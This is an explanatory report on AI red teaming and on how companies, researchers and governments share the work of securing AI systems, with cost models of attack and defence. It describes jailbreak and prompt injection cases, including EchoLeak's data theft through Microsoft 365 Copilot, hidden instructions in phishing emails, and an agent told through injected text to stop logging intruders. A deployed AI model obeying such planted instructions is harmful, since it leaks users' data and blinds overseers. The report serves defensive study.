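# How companies, partners and governments share the work of securing AI systems

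## AI red teaming and the parties who share the work

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker or a careless user would, to find its failures before others do. The system may be a chatbot, an image generator or an AI agent, which uses tools to take actions such as browsing, running code or sending messages. After a red team finds a failure, someone has to retrain the model or change the product, warn other companies whose products share the weakness, and pursue any criminals who have already used it. Different organisations do these jobs, and each has powers and information that the others lack.

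The definition of red teaming is loose. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought people from universities, government and industry to a workshop on AI testing. They generally agreed that red teaming involves playing the adversary and that the field had no best practices for doing it. Some practitioners dispute that red teaming has to be adversarial. Microsoft's red team plays harmless users as well as attackers, and Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, think a harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when an attacker elicits it on purpose.

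However red teaming is defined, it can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. CSET warns against treating a promise to red-team a model as an assurance that the model will be safe, as people often do. The results apply to one version of a system under particular conditions, and they can change if the model, its defences or the make-up of the team changes.

### Neighbouring practices

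A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to many models to compare their scores. It can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm. Microsoft's red team, for example, studied persuasion by testing whether a language model could run a scam from start to finish. The team jailbroke a model (got it past its built-in refusals), gave it information on persuasion tactics and connected it to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. A red team's findings can later become a benchmark.

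In an ordinary penetration test, a specialist tries to break into a network or application through flaws in its code or configuration. Exploiting such a flaw usually works every time, and engineers can explain why. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) compares attacks on AI to deceiving a person, because the attacker talks the model into misbehaving and the same words may fail several times before they succeed. AI red teams therefore have to repeat their tests. When Microsoft's testers checked an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues for a much broader definition, in which red teams also ask whether a system should be built at all, and criticises AI companies for mostly testing systems that already exist. This standard is stricter than most company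 red teams would recognise, but the criticism about timing seems fair.

Using AI as a tool to defend ordinary software is a separate activity from AI red teaming. TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House* describes Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as allegedly able to find software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. People can easily confuse the two activities because governments handle them together. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, provides for government tests of how well AI models can hack and for a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws in software generally and the distribution of patches. The hacking tests are not strictly red teaming either, since they measure what a model can do rather than whether its defences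 hold, but in practice people use the terms interchangeably.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is everything a company builds around the model: the instructions it receives, the databases it can search, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use and the ordinary software that connects these. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service, though one company can be both.

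Two cases from Bullwinkel and colleagues show why the distinction matters for repairs. In the first, a video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common component for handling video, and an attacker could have used a malicious file to reach internal resources. The fix was to update the component and isolate it from the network. In the second, researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the pieces in which the text was sent. Only a safer way of transmitting the data could prevent this. Retraining the model would not have fixed either flaw, and a team that tested only the model would have missed both.

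Fabian and Rosenblatt go further and say that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a company has put the model into a product and given it the ability to act. The reasoning is that, apart from stealing the model itself, an attacker gains little by fooling a program that has no access to anything. The attacker gains more if the program is connected to business documents or the lock on a front door. They publish no count to support "vast majority", and the claim concerns security in the narrow sense. A model can do harm outside any product, for example by helping a user plan a crime, so tests of models remain necessary. But CSET notes that most red-teaming exercises cover a single model in isolation, partly because testers are short of time. Such exercises miss problems in how the model interacts with other systems, such as a search engine it consults.

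### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards against misuse, which are refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that unlocks a single answer. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepted pictures as well as text and found that it usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this also makes a model easier to jailbreak.

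In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them against its user's interest. This works because a language model cannot reliably tell text it should summarise from instructions it should obey. Databases had a similar problem, and programmers learned to force their input into a strict format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that nobody can do that to ordinary language. Smith (2026) reports two crude attempts in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*. Lawyers in Brazil wrote into a petition an order for the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, which the system flagged and blocked. A litigant in Connecticut lost his electronic filing privileges after hiding white text that told any AI reviewer to side with him. When the target is an agent,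 people also call the attack agent hijacking, and the damage can go well beyond a bad summary. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a technical director at the security firm Check Point describes intruders who planted a line of text in their web requests. It told an AI agent reviewing a company's security logs to stop recording their activity for ten minutes, and the agent complied.

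### One email and five defenders

A scammer can target an AI assistant that summarises a user's email by sending a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to display a malicious link. The user, who trusts the summary, then clicks on the link. Microsoft's red team presented this as a textbook illustration in January 2025. By October 2026, the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails with instructions for both the person and the AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *Phishing, le email nascoste ingannano anche gli assistenti AI* explains that the hidden instructions can make the summary present the scam as legitimate or even urgent.

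In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs privately showed Microsoft that a single email could make its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, gather confidential material from a user's files and send it to an outsider without the user clicking anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said it knew of no case in which the flaw had been used against customers.

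Only the model's developer can change the model itself, and it can train the model to rank its operator's instructions above any text it finds in a document. Such training lowers the success rate of attacks, but not to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model fed untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its context. They therefore set a more modest aim of making attacks cost more than they are worth.

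The product team decides what reaches the model and what can leave it. EchoLeak got past Copilot's classifier for injected instructions, its filter that removed outside links from answers, and its rule about which sites answers could load content from. A product team can also label outside text as untrusted, strip out hidden content, or keep external email away from the assistant, though excluding email makes the assistant less useful. Filters need constant upkeep because each new way of disguising text gives attackers another way past them.

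The email provider can stop a message before it reaches the user or the assistant. Its filters work best against openly malicious mail, but the EchoLeak message had no malware attached and read like a normal business request to a colleague. Reddy and Gujral assume that such a message would be delivered.

The customer's administrator controls which mailboxes and files the assistant may open, and an assistant with no access to the payroll cannot leak it. But the administrator cannot repair a service that runs on someone else's computers, and may not see the attack. In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent connected to Gmail, the stolen data left from the service's side. The customer's own monitoring might therefore not detect the theft, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

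Only police and prosecutors can hold the sender accountable. Under the White House order, the US Attorney General is to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which seems to cover a scammer who turns a victim's own assistant against him. But police and prosecutors usually get involved after the harm is done, and they depend on the other parties for evidence. If the only trace of the theft is in the AI company's records, an investigation cannot proceed until the company hands them over.

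Although Microsoft made the assistant and much of the software around it, it did not deploy a full fix until May 2025, about four months after the report. Customers did not have to do anything because Microsoft runs the service itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier email-borne flaw in the same assistant that took from February to July 2024 to fix. Aim Labs had a new route to a user's private data within about six months of that repair. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that closing one route does little to prevent the next. There is also no obvious reason for repairs to go faster when separate companies own the layers.

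### The parties

The email example leaves out several organisations that matter elsewhere. A fuller list, with what each can do that the others cannot:

- A company's red team can attack a product before release, with permission and with the people who built it close at hand.
- Product teams can change the product itself, which at Microsoft the red team does not do.
- Suppliers, whether they provide a model or an ordinary component such as FFmpeg, can fix a flaw at its source for every product that contains their part.
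- Testing firms can carry specialist skills, and experience of how other clients' systems failed, from one company to the next.
- Customers can decide what data and what powers an AI system gets inside their own organisation.
- Independent researchers can look where nobody asked them to look and publish what they find, as Aim Labs did.
- Government institutes can test models against classified knowledge of threats. The main ones here are CAISI, the US testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK government's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and had become CAISSI by October 2026; UK AISI was the AI Safety Institute until 2025.
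- Sharing bodies, such as the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) that serve single industries, can carry a warning from the first organisation under attack to its competitors.
- Standards bodies can settle common terms and methods, so that one company's test result means something to another.
- Legislators can make any of this compulsory.

### How the arrangement grew

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. The Prussian army adopted one in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy, and American planners kept the colours for Cold War simulations of the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had red teams probe classified computer systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues.

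Microsoft formally set up its AI red team in 2018, when the work covered conventional security flaws and inputs that fooled older kinds of machine learning. Three months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Microsoft released a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, its first product to connect a language model to other software in this way. In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products and had turned to automated tools because people could no longer test everything by hand.

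Governments joined this work later. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The June 2026 order brought in the security agencies. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and it rules out any compulsory licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the framework for these tests by their August deadline.

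The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under this design, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. CAISI had no permanent leader by November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Companies that were not part of a given test therefore have no public report to learn from.

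## How defenders raise the cost of an attack

In the last of their eight lessons, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. They disagree with the founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc., who describe safety as a technical problem that engineering and science can solve. The Microsoft team would welcome such breakthroughs but thinks it is unrealistic to expect technology alone to guarantee safety, since people make mistakes and an attacker with enough resources can defeat any system. The team aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth, a goal it takes from ordinary computer security.

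Red teams help through break-fix cycles, repeated rounds of testing and repairing the same system. Each round removes the attacks that the testers found, so an attacker has to look for something harder. Microsoft used this method to train its Phi-3 models to behave safely. Because a repair can also introduce a new weakness, the Microsoft team thinks that having attackers and defenders work continually side by side ("purple teaming") may make attacks harder than a single round would. Regulation can also help by requiring companies to adopt stricter security practices and by threatening attackers with punishment.

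Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to be contained much as buffer overflows have been. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than its memory space can hold, and an attacker uses the excess to take control. These flaws were a serious problem in the early 2000s and still exist, but safer design and layers of defence have largely contained them. The comparison may be too optimistic, since a program can check the length of an input exactly but cannot reliably pick out an instruction. Defences also had a long way to go in January 2025, when the team judged that most models took little effort to jailbreak.

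### The theorem behind the argument

Microsoft's doubts about guarantees rest partly on a theorem from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). The team paraphrases it as saying that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The original theorem is narrower because it covers kinds of behaviour, such as racism or agreeableness, rather than specific outputs, and applies only to models that meet certain conditions.

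They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed a prompt, and safety training makes it small. But a language model continues a text in keeping with what came before. If the prompt consists of sentences that the ill-behaved source would be much likelier to write, the model's weight shifts towards that source. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by a factor of roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

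(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

After such a prompt, the average score of the model's next sentence is less than γ + ε. Here γ is a negative number, the highest average score the ill-behaved source ever gets, and ε is a margin the attacker can make as small as they like.

Because of the logarithm, training alone adds little protection. If training makes the ill-behaved source a million times rarer, log 1/α rises by about 14. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Meta's LLaMA models, so the prompt guaranteed to work grows by only one to three sentences.

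The proof needs several assumptions:

- The ill-behaved source has some weight to begin with (α is above zero), and it stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt.
- The two sources remain distinguishable however long the text gets.
- The model's weights are frozen, so the attacker can influence it only through the prompt and the defender does not intervene in its internal workings while it runs.
- Only the next sentence counts. A long answer would need a different scoring rule and different values of α and β.

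Since the theorem concerns average behaviour, it does not guarantee any particular output, such as correct instructions on a subject the model has barely learned. Microsoft therefore claims more than Wolf and colleagues proved when it says "any output". The proof also does not give an attacker a usable prompt, because it constructs the prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved source, which an attacker cannot extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues worked around this by training a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to misbehave and feeding its sentences to the ordinary version, which began to misbehave after a few of them. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one small model from 2023 and covers fairly mild behaviours.

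Wolf and colleagues also studied some simple defences. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the prompt the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating n answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences to that prompt. In a conversation, the attacker must also write more to overcome the model's refusals. Worryingly, β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, though they leave the question open.

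The theorem applies only to the model itself. It leaves out account bans, the police and outside filters that could reject a prompt full of abuse. It gives a good reason to stop expecting perfect refusals, but it doesn't measure how much effort and risk an attack on a company's whole product would involve.

### The attacker's sum

An attacker's expected profit can be approximated as:

Profit = k(pV − c) − F − qL

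In this formula, k is the number of targets, p the chance of success against each, V the value of a success and c the cost of attacking one target. F is the one-off cost of developing the attack, q the chance of punishment and L the size of the punishment in money. The figures in the table are invented. In every row the attack works half the time (p = 0.5), a success is worth $10,000 and each target costs $500 to attack, so the attacker expects to make $4,500 per target before subtracting the development cost and the expected punishment.

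| Situation | Targets (k) | Development cost (F) | Expected penalty (qL) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack, defenders do not share | 5 | $20,000 | $0 | $2,500 |
| A shared fix protects everyone after the first target | 1 | $20,000 | $0 | −$15,500 |
| Automation makes the attack cheap to develop | 1 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,500 |
| The attacker also risks punishment | 1 | $2,000 | $3,000 | −$500 |

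The $3,000 penalty could be, for example, a 3% chance of a punishment worth $100,000 to avoid.

To break even, the attacker needs (F + qL)/(pV − c) targets, which is 4.4 in the first row and 0.4 in the third. When one target is enough to cover the development cost, even an immediate warning from the first victim comes too late to deter anyone. The defenders then have to find the flaw before the attacker does, make punishment more likely, or make each attempt less rewarding. If better safeguards cut the success rate from 50% to 5%, the expected revenue per target falls to $500, which is what the attempt costs, so the attacker cannot recover any development cost no matter how many targets he tries.

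The closest published relative of this formula is about burglary by computer. Schechter and Smith (2016), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, a paper they first presented in 2003, consider a thief who has found an unreported flaw in a product that many organisations use. An organisation cannot call itself safe just because finding the flaw would cost more than the thief could steal from that organisation, since he can spread the cost over all the others. For a thief who robs one victim after another, they calculate the value of the flaw as:

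Value = (expected loot per theft − expected punishment per theft) / chance that each theft exposes the flaw

Exposure here means that defenders discover the flaw and repair it. If each theft has a 20% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief gets five attempts on average, as in the first row of the table. Raising the chance to 40% cuts the average to two and a half attempts, which bring in $11,250 against a development cost of $20,000. The thief would only break even at 22.5%. Defenders who share information can therefore make the whole campaign unprofitable by modestly raising the chance of detection, without having to stop every theft after the first.

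Schechter and Smith also argue that an organisation known for reporting attacks is a less attractive victim, because robbing it endangers the thief's future income. They cite a study of ordinary burglary that found thieves were less likely to rob households that showed signs they would report the crime.

A thief who automates an attack and hits all his targets at once can ignore later repairs, but each extra target raises the chance that he is caught and loses everything he has taken. If every target holds equal loot and adds one percentage point to that chance, he does best by attacking about 50. If each adds five points, he does best by attacking about 10. Identical defences keep the added risk low, because a method that beats one of them undetected will probably beat the rest. Schechter and Smith therefore favour varied and customised defences, and note that a thief can buy an off-the-shelf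 security tool and practise against it. The same reasoning should apply to an AI filter that many companies use and anyone can download.

Many possible attacks never happen because they cost too much per target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is his dog's name. An attacker who guesses it may get into one account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that protecting ordinary internet users against every possible attack is the wrong approach to crime for profit, because criminals need methods that are profitable on average across a large population.

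### Repeated attempts and layers of defence

Attacks on AI often fail several times before they work, which gives monitoring a chance to intervene. Let p now be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and d the chance that it gets the attacker's account banned. Assume that the two are independent, that the chances never change and that a success counts even if the ban follows immediately. The attacker gets to try again only if the attempt neither succeeds nor triggers a ban. The chance S of succeeding before a ban is therefore:

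S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which gives:

S = p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a ban, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned, S, is about 17%. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed, after 100 attempts on average. Doubling the chance of a ban to 10% lowers S to about 9%, and so does halving the chance of success. In this range, doubling the share of attempts that its monitoring team catches helps a company about as much as halving how often its model fails.

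A banned attacker can open another account. If each account had the same odds of success, the attacker would need about six on average, and ten would give an 84% chance of at least one success. Bans make an attack much harder when each account requires a verified identity or a payment history, but add little difficulty when accounts are free and anonymous. Assuming constant odds also understates the attacker's chances, because attackers learn from failure, and some will rehearse on a similar model that nobody monitors.

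Layering defences helps less when they tend to miss the same attacks. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks. The combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the attacks that got past the first, and so on. For example, if the second filter misses 60% of what the first missed, and the third misses 80% of what remains, the combined miss rate is 4.8%, or 48 times the rate for independent filters.

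AI safeguards can fail together for several reasons. Two filters may have learned from the same examples or may be versions of the same model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that large models can often read encoded text that smaller ones cannot. A small filter in front of a large model could therefore pass a message that only the large model can read, and a second small filter would not help.

Feedback can undo much of the benefit of layers, even when the layers fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of beating each of three layers. He needs 1,000 attempts on average if he learns only whether the whole attack worked, but about 30 if he can tell which layer stopped him and can keep the part of his attack that beat the earlier ones. Companies therefore have good reason not to tell users which safeguard blocked a request, though this also hinders honest researchers and customers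 whose legitimate requests fail.

Layers can also fail because of the people who run them. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding a backup can make a system less reliable, because each person leaves the work to the others. A product team may put less effort into blocking an attack if it expects the model's developer to block it.

### Who pays for shared defence

Economists call this free riding. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2002) shows that its effects depend on how individual efforts combine. In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when companies pool their records to spot a criminal campaign. In the weakest-link case, it depends on whoever does least. A criminal who wants something that any of ten chatbots could provide will go to the one with the weakest safeguards. In the best-shot case, only the greatest effort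 counts, as when one company's solution works for all of them.

In an invented example, a failure would cost company A $100 million and company B $20 million. Each $5 million that either company spends on security cuts the remaining chance of failure by 63%, and smaller sums have a proportionate effect.

When security depends on total effort, A spends until the chance of failure is 5%. Beyond that point, another dollar spent on security would save A less than a dollar. B has even less reason to spend, so it pays nothing. If the two acted together to minimise their combined costs, they would spend until the chance of failure fell to 4.2%. B's free riding is therefore unfair to A but reduces security only slightly.

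When security depends on the weakest link, B stops spending once the chance of failure falls to 25%. A would like to go further, but its extra spending would be wasted while B remains weak. If they acted together, they would reduce the chance to 8.3%. A therefore has good reason to help B pay for security, even if B is a competitor.

In the best-shot case, as in the total-effort case, the company with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. Varian also finds that adding parties with different costs tends to make a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. It tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone for whom the work is expensive.

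In the total-effort case, a company that acts first may deliberately do nothing and leave the work to a second company that cares somewhat less. Acting in sequence never makes the system more reliable than choosing at the same time, and it can make it less reliable. AI developers act first because they finish a model before deployers add their own protections. A developer could in principle leave the work to deployers, although its own reputation gives it a reason not to.

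The right legal remedy also depends on which case applies. When security depends on total effort, Varian would fine the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, and set the fine equal to the other parties' losses. When it depends on the weakest link, he recommends a standard of care, which is an economic argument for minimum security rules. A company would then pay for a failure only if it did less than the standard required.

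*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to prevent breaches. If one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other. In one numerical example, the firms would spend 10 and 8 units without sharing. With a fixed amount of sharing, they cut their spending to about 7 and 6 units and are exactly as secure as before. The best joint outcome would be for them to spend about 15 units in total instead of 13, which would make both safer.

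Sharing information can even reduce security. In another of their examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the added risk costs it, but its customers might be worse off if they bear losses that the firm does not count.

These results assume that somebody can force the firms to share. Gordon and colleagues find that when each firm decides for itself how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. A firm that shares more allows its partner to spend less on security, and the partner then has less of value to share in return. This happens even though the model leaves out any advantage a firm might gain from a rival's breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information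 Sharing* lists further reasons that firms don't share: the risk of breaking privacy or antitrust law, the benefit to competitors, and the fear that news of an attack will hurt sales or the share price.

Gordon and colleagues propose that a sharing body charge each member for other members' actual losses, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then have a financial interest in protecting the others, and the payments would balance out if all behaved well. But the body would need to know each member's potential losses and how much that member's spending reduces its risk. That seems difficult in AI security, where companies struggle to estimate those figures even for themselves.

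### Where the argument fails

Some attackers do not want money. Schechter and Smith distinguish terrorists from thieves because terrorists benefit from damage even if they take nothing, and probably believe they have less to lose if caught. A government's spies may also accept a cost that no criminal would. Making an attack harder or more expensive still matters if such attackers run out of money, time or skill, but defenders cannot assume that they will avoid an attack because it is unprofitable.

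An attacker can still profit against a very good defence if the prize is large enough. If a success is worth $10 million, an attack that works once in a thousand tries brings in an average of $10,000 per target, twice as much as the attack in the table that works half the time. The formula also includes only the attacker's gain, which may be far less than the victims' losses. Making theft unprofitable may be an adequate standard for a shopping assistant, but it would be a poor one for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Herley accepts that protecting against every attack is appropriate where the stakes demand high assurance.

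Automation also weakens the argument, because it lowers all of the attacker's costs. *Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda, describes a simple model that Carlini and colleagues published in May 2025. In the model, an attacker's profit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. If language models cut that cost far enough, criminals can profit from thousands of obscure programs that each have few users and were previously not worth attacking.

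Defenders can automate too. Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, its own free software for generating and scoring attacks in bulk. Varian analyzes a contest between one attacker and one defender by comparing each side's cost of effort with the value it places on winning. If the defender's ratio of cost to value is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to work as hard as it can and still faces attacks. Automation would leave the outcome unchanged if it lowered both sides' cost of effort equally, but it may not.

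The argument for sharing also depends on fixes working in more than one place. Schechter and Smith admit that a patch protects only those who install it, and that many organisations are slow to do so. With AI there may be no patch to install. Retraining one company's model does not protect another's, and a filter tuned to one product may block legitimate requests in another. In the first row of the table, a fix that saved just one of the four remaining targets would turn the attacker's profit into a loss. If the attack cost $10,000 to develop instead of $20,000, the fix would have to save three of the four. If it cost $4,000, the fix would not deter the attacker even if it saved all four.

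## How red teams and product teams divide the work inside a company

Microsoft's AI red team looks for weaknesses in the company's products and leaves the repairs to the product teams, which have the resources for them. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, compared her team to an indicator light. She compared the product developers and the platform security engineers, who build protections that many products can share, to mechanics. Other teams run the benchmarks.

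### Choosing a target

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested about 100 products, of which 45% were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants), according to SC Media. About three-quarters of these products were therefore systems rather than models alone. The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

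Between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through Microsoft's pre-release review. The red team's 100 or so operations cannot have covered most of them, even though one operation can cover several products, so the product teams' own tests matter a great deal. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software sorts it by risk to determine which requirements apply. A wrong answer could lead to too lenient a review of a dangerous product, which is presumably why Microsoft has added quality checks to the process.

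Once the red team has a product to test, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise it to start with the harm that could result and work backwards to how an attacker could cause it. The harms and attacks to test depend on what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, encoded text is little use against a small model that cannot read it. Testing the same model is more urgent when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story.

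Google's AI red team first decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It gets information on current criminals and spies from Google's threat intelligence teams, on abusive content from a separate red team in Trust and Safety, and on new attack methods from researchers at Google DeepMind. Fabian and Rosenblatt say the team uses this material to separate practical attacks from those that are still too theoretical. They note that real attacks on AI have been rare so far, so the team has much less history to learn from than red teams in ordinary security.

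### Running the attack

An attack can involve parts of a system that belong to different teams. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to learn about an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A team responsible for only one of these steps might have considered that step harmless.

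Google's AI specialists often work with its traditional red team because an attack on an AI system may first require access to an internal computer. The traditional team can break in and give the AI team that access. Fabian and Rosenblatt argue that these joint operations are more realistic, since an attacker will take the easiest route regardless of how the company divides its teams.

The rules of engagement limit the AI red team to systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. The testers may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They also may not touch real customer data, so they set up artificial accounts to attack. They keep a detailed log of everything they do, which helps the defenders (the "blue team") tell the test from a real attack during the exercise. Afterwards, the two sides compare the log with what the defenders detected. The comparison can show that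 the defenders missed an attack, which is a separate finding from the product flaw that the attack used and needs a different repair by different people.

### Writing up the finding

Microsoft's red team describes each finding under five headings: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For the video-processing product, the system was the application and the actor was a malicious user. His techniques were to scan the services behind the application and send one of them a specially made file. The weakness was in the outdated FFmpeg component, and it let him make the company's server send requests on his behalf. The impact was access to internal resources.

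Separating the weakness from the impact helps the company decide who should make the repair. If the report had recorded only that an AI product exposed internal resources, someone might have sent it to the people who train the model. Those people were the right ones to repair the model that followed instructions inside pictures, because its weakness was poor safety training. A weakness may also need more than one repair. Isolating FFmpeg as well as updating it should limit the damage if somebody finds another flaw in it.

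The write-up also has to let the product team reproduce the failure. A list of steps is enough for a flaw like the one in FFmpeg, but when a chatbot gives bad advice to a suicidal user, the product team needs to know how often the failure occurs and why the testers consider the answer harmful. Microsoft's red team has played distressed users in long conversations with chatbots, and is working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. It brings in outside experts when it cannot assess an answer about medicine or weapons itself.

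A second AI model can score answers in bulk. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less reliable in specialised fields. Microsoft researchers have since found significant problems with the validity of common red-teaming measures and of AI judges, so a product team has reason to ask how the red team measured a failure rate before starting a repair.

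### Rating the severity

Microsoft uses severity ratings to decide which flaws to repair first, giving priority to those in its online services that it rates Important or Critical. By November 2019, its engineers had a supplement covering AI flaws (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). In August 2023, Microsoft announced a fuller scale, partly so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss flaws in the same terms (Microsoft, 2023).

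Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical on its published scale if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. EchoLeak fits that description. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. If the attacker can only change what the model writes, Microsoft treats the flaw as a content issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. Poisoning a model's training data is Critical if the model makes decisions about other people or shows them its output, but Low if only the attacker is affected. Getting a model to reveal its hidden operating instructions is out of scope.

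These distinctions work well for stolen data, but they don't determine how to rate an attack that succeeds only sometimes. Microsoft considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but its scale sets no success rate at which a prompt injection becomes more serious. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that testers often don't know how likely a harmful answer is, why the prompt produced it, or which other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) also identifies the probabilistic behaviour of AI systems as an obstacle to classifying, reporting and repairing their flaws.

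A sensible rating of a failure also has to account for how many people use the product and whether anything stops an attacker from trying again. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, a small team testing an internal tool may never see it, but in a product with a million requests a day it would happen about 1,000 times daily. An attacker who can retry automatically might get the answer in an afternoon.

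After restoring access to its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many different tasks it works on
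- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of its scores sets a minimum rating, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if a fix is unlikely soon. The red team cannot judge that alone, so the engineers who would make the fix have to take part in the rating.

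The first measure depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Such a jailbreak would have been serious before then, but it would now score zero because any scanner can find the flaw. This is reasonable as a measure of added danger, but it means a finding can become less severe without anyone fixing anything. It also gives a developer an incentive to argue that other models are just as capable. Anthropic made that argument about a real jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, although it repaired the flaw anyway.

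### Choosing the repair

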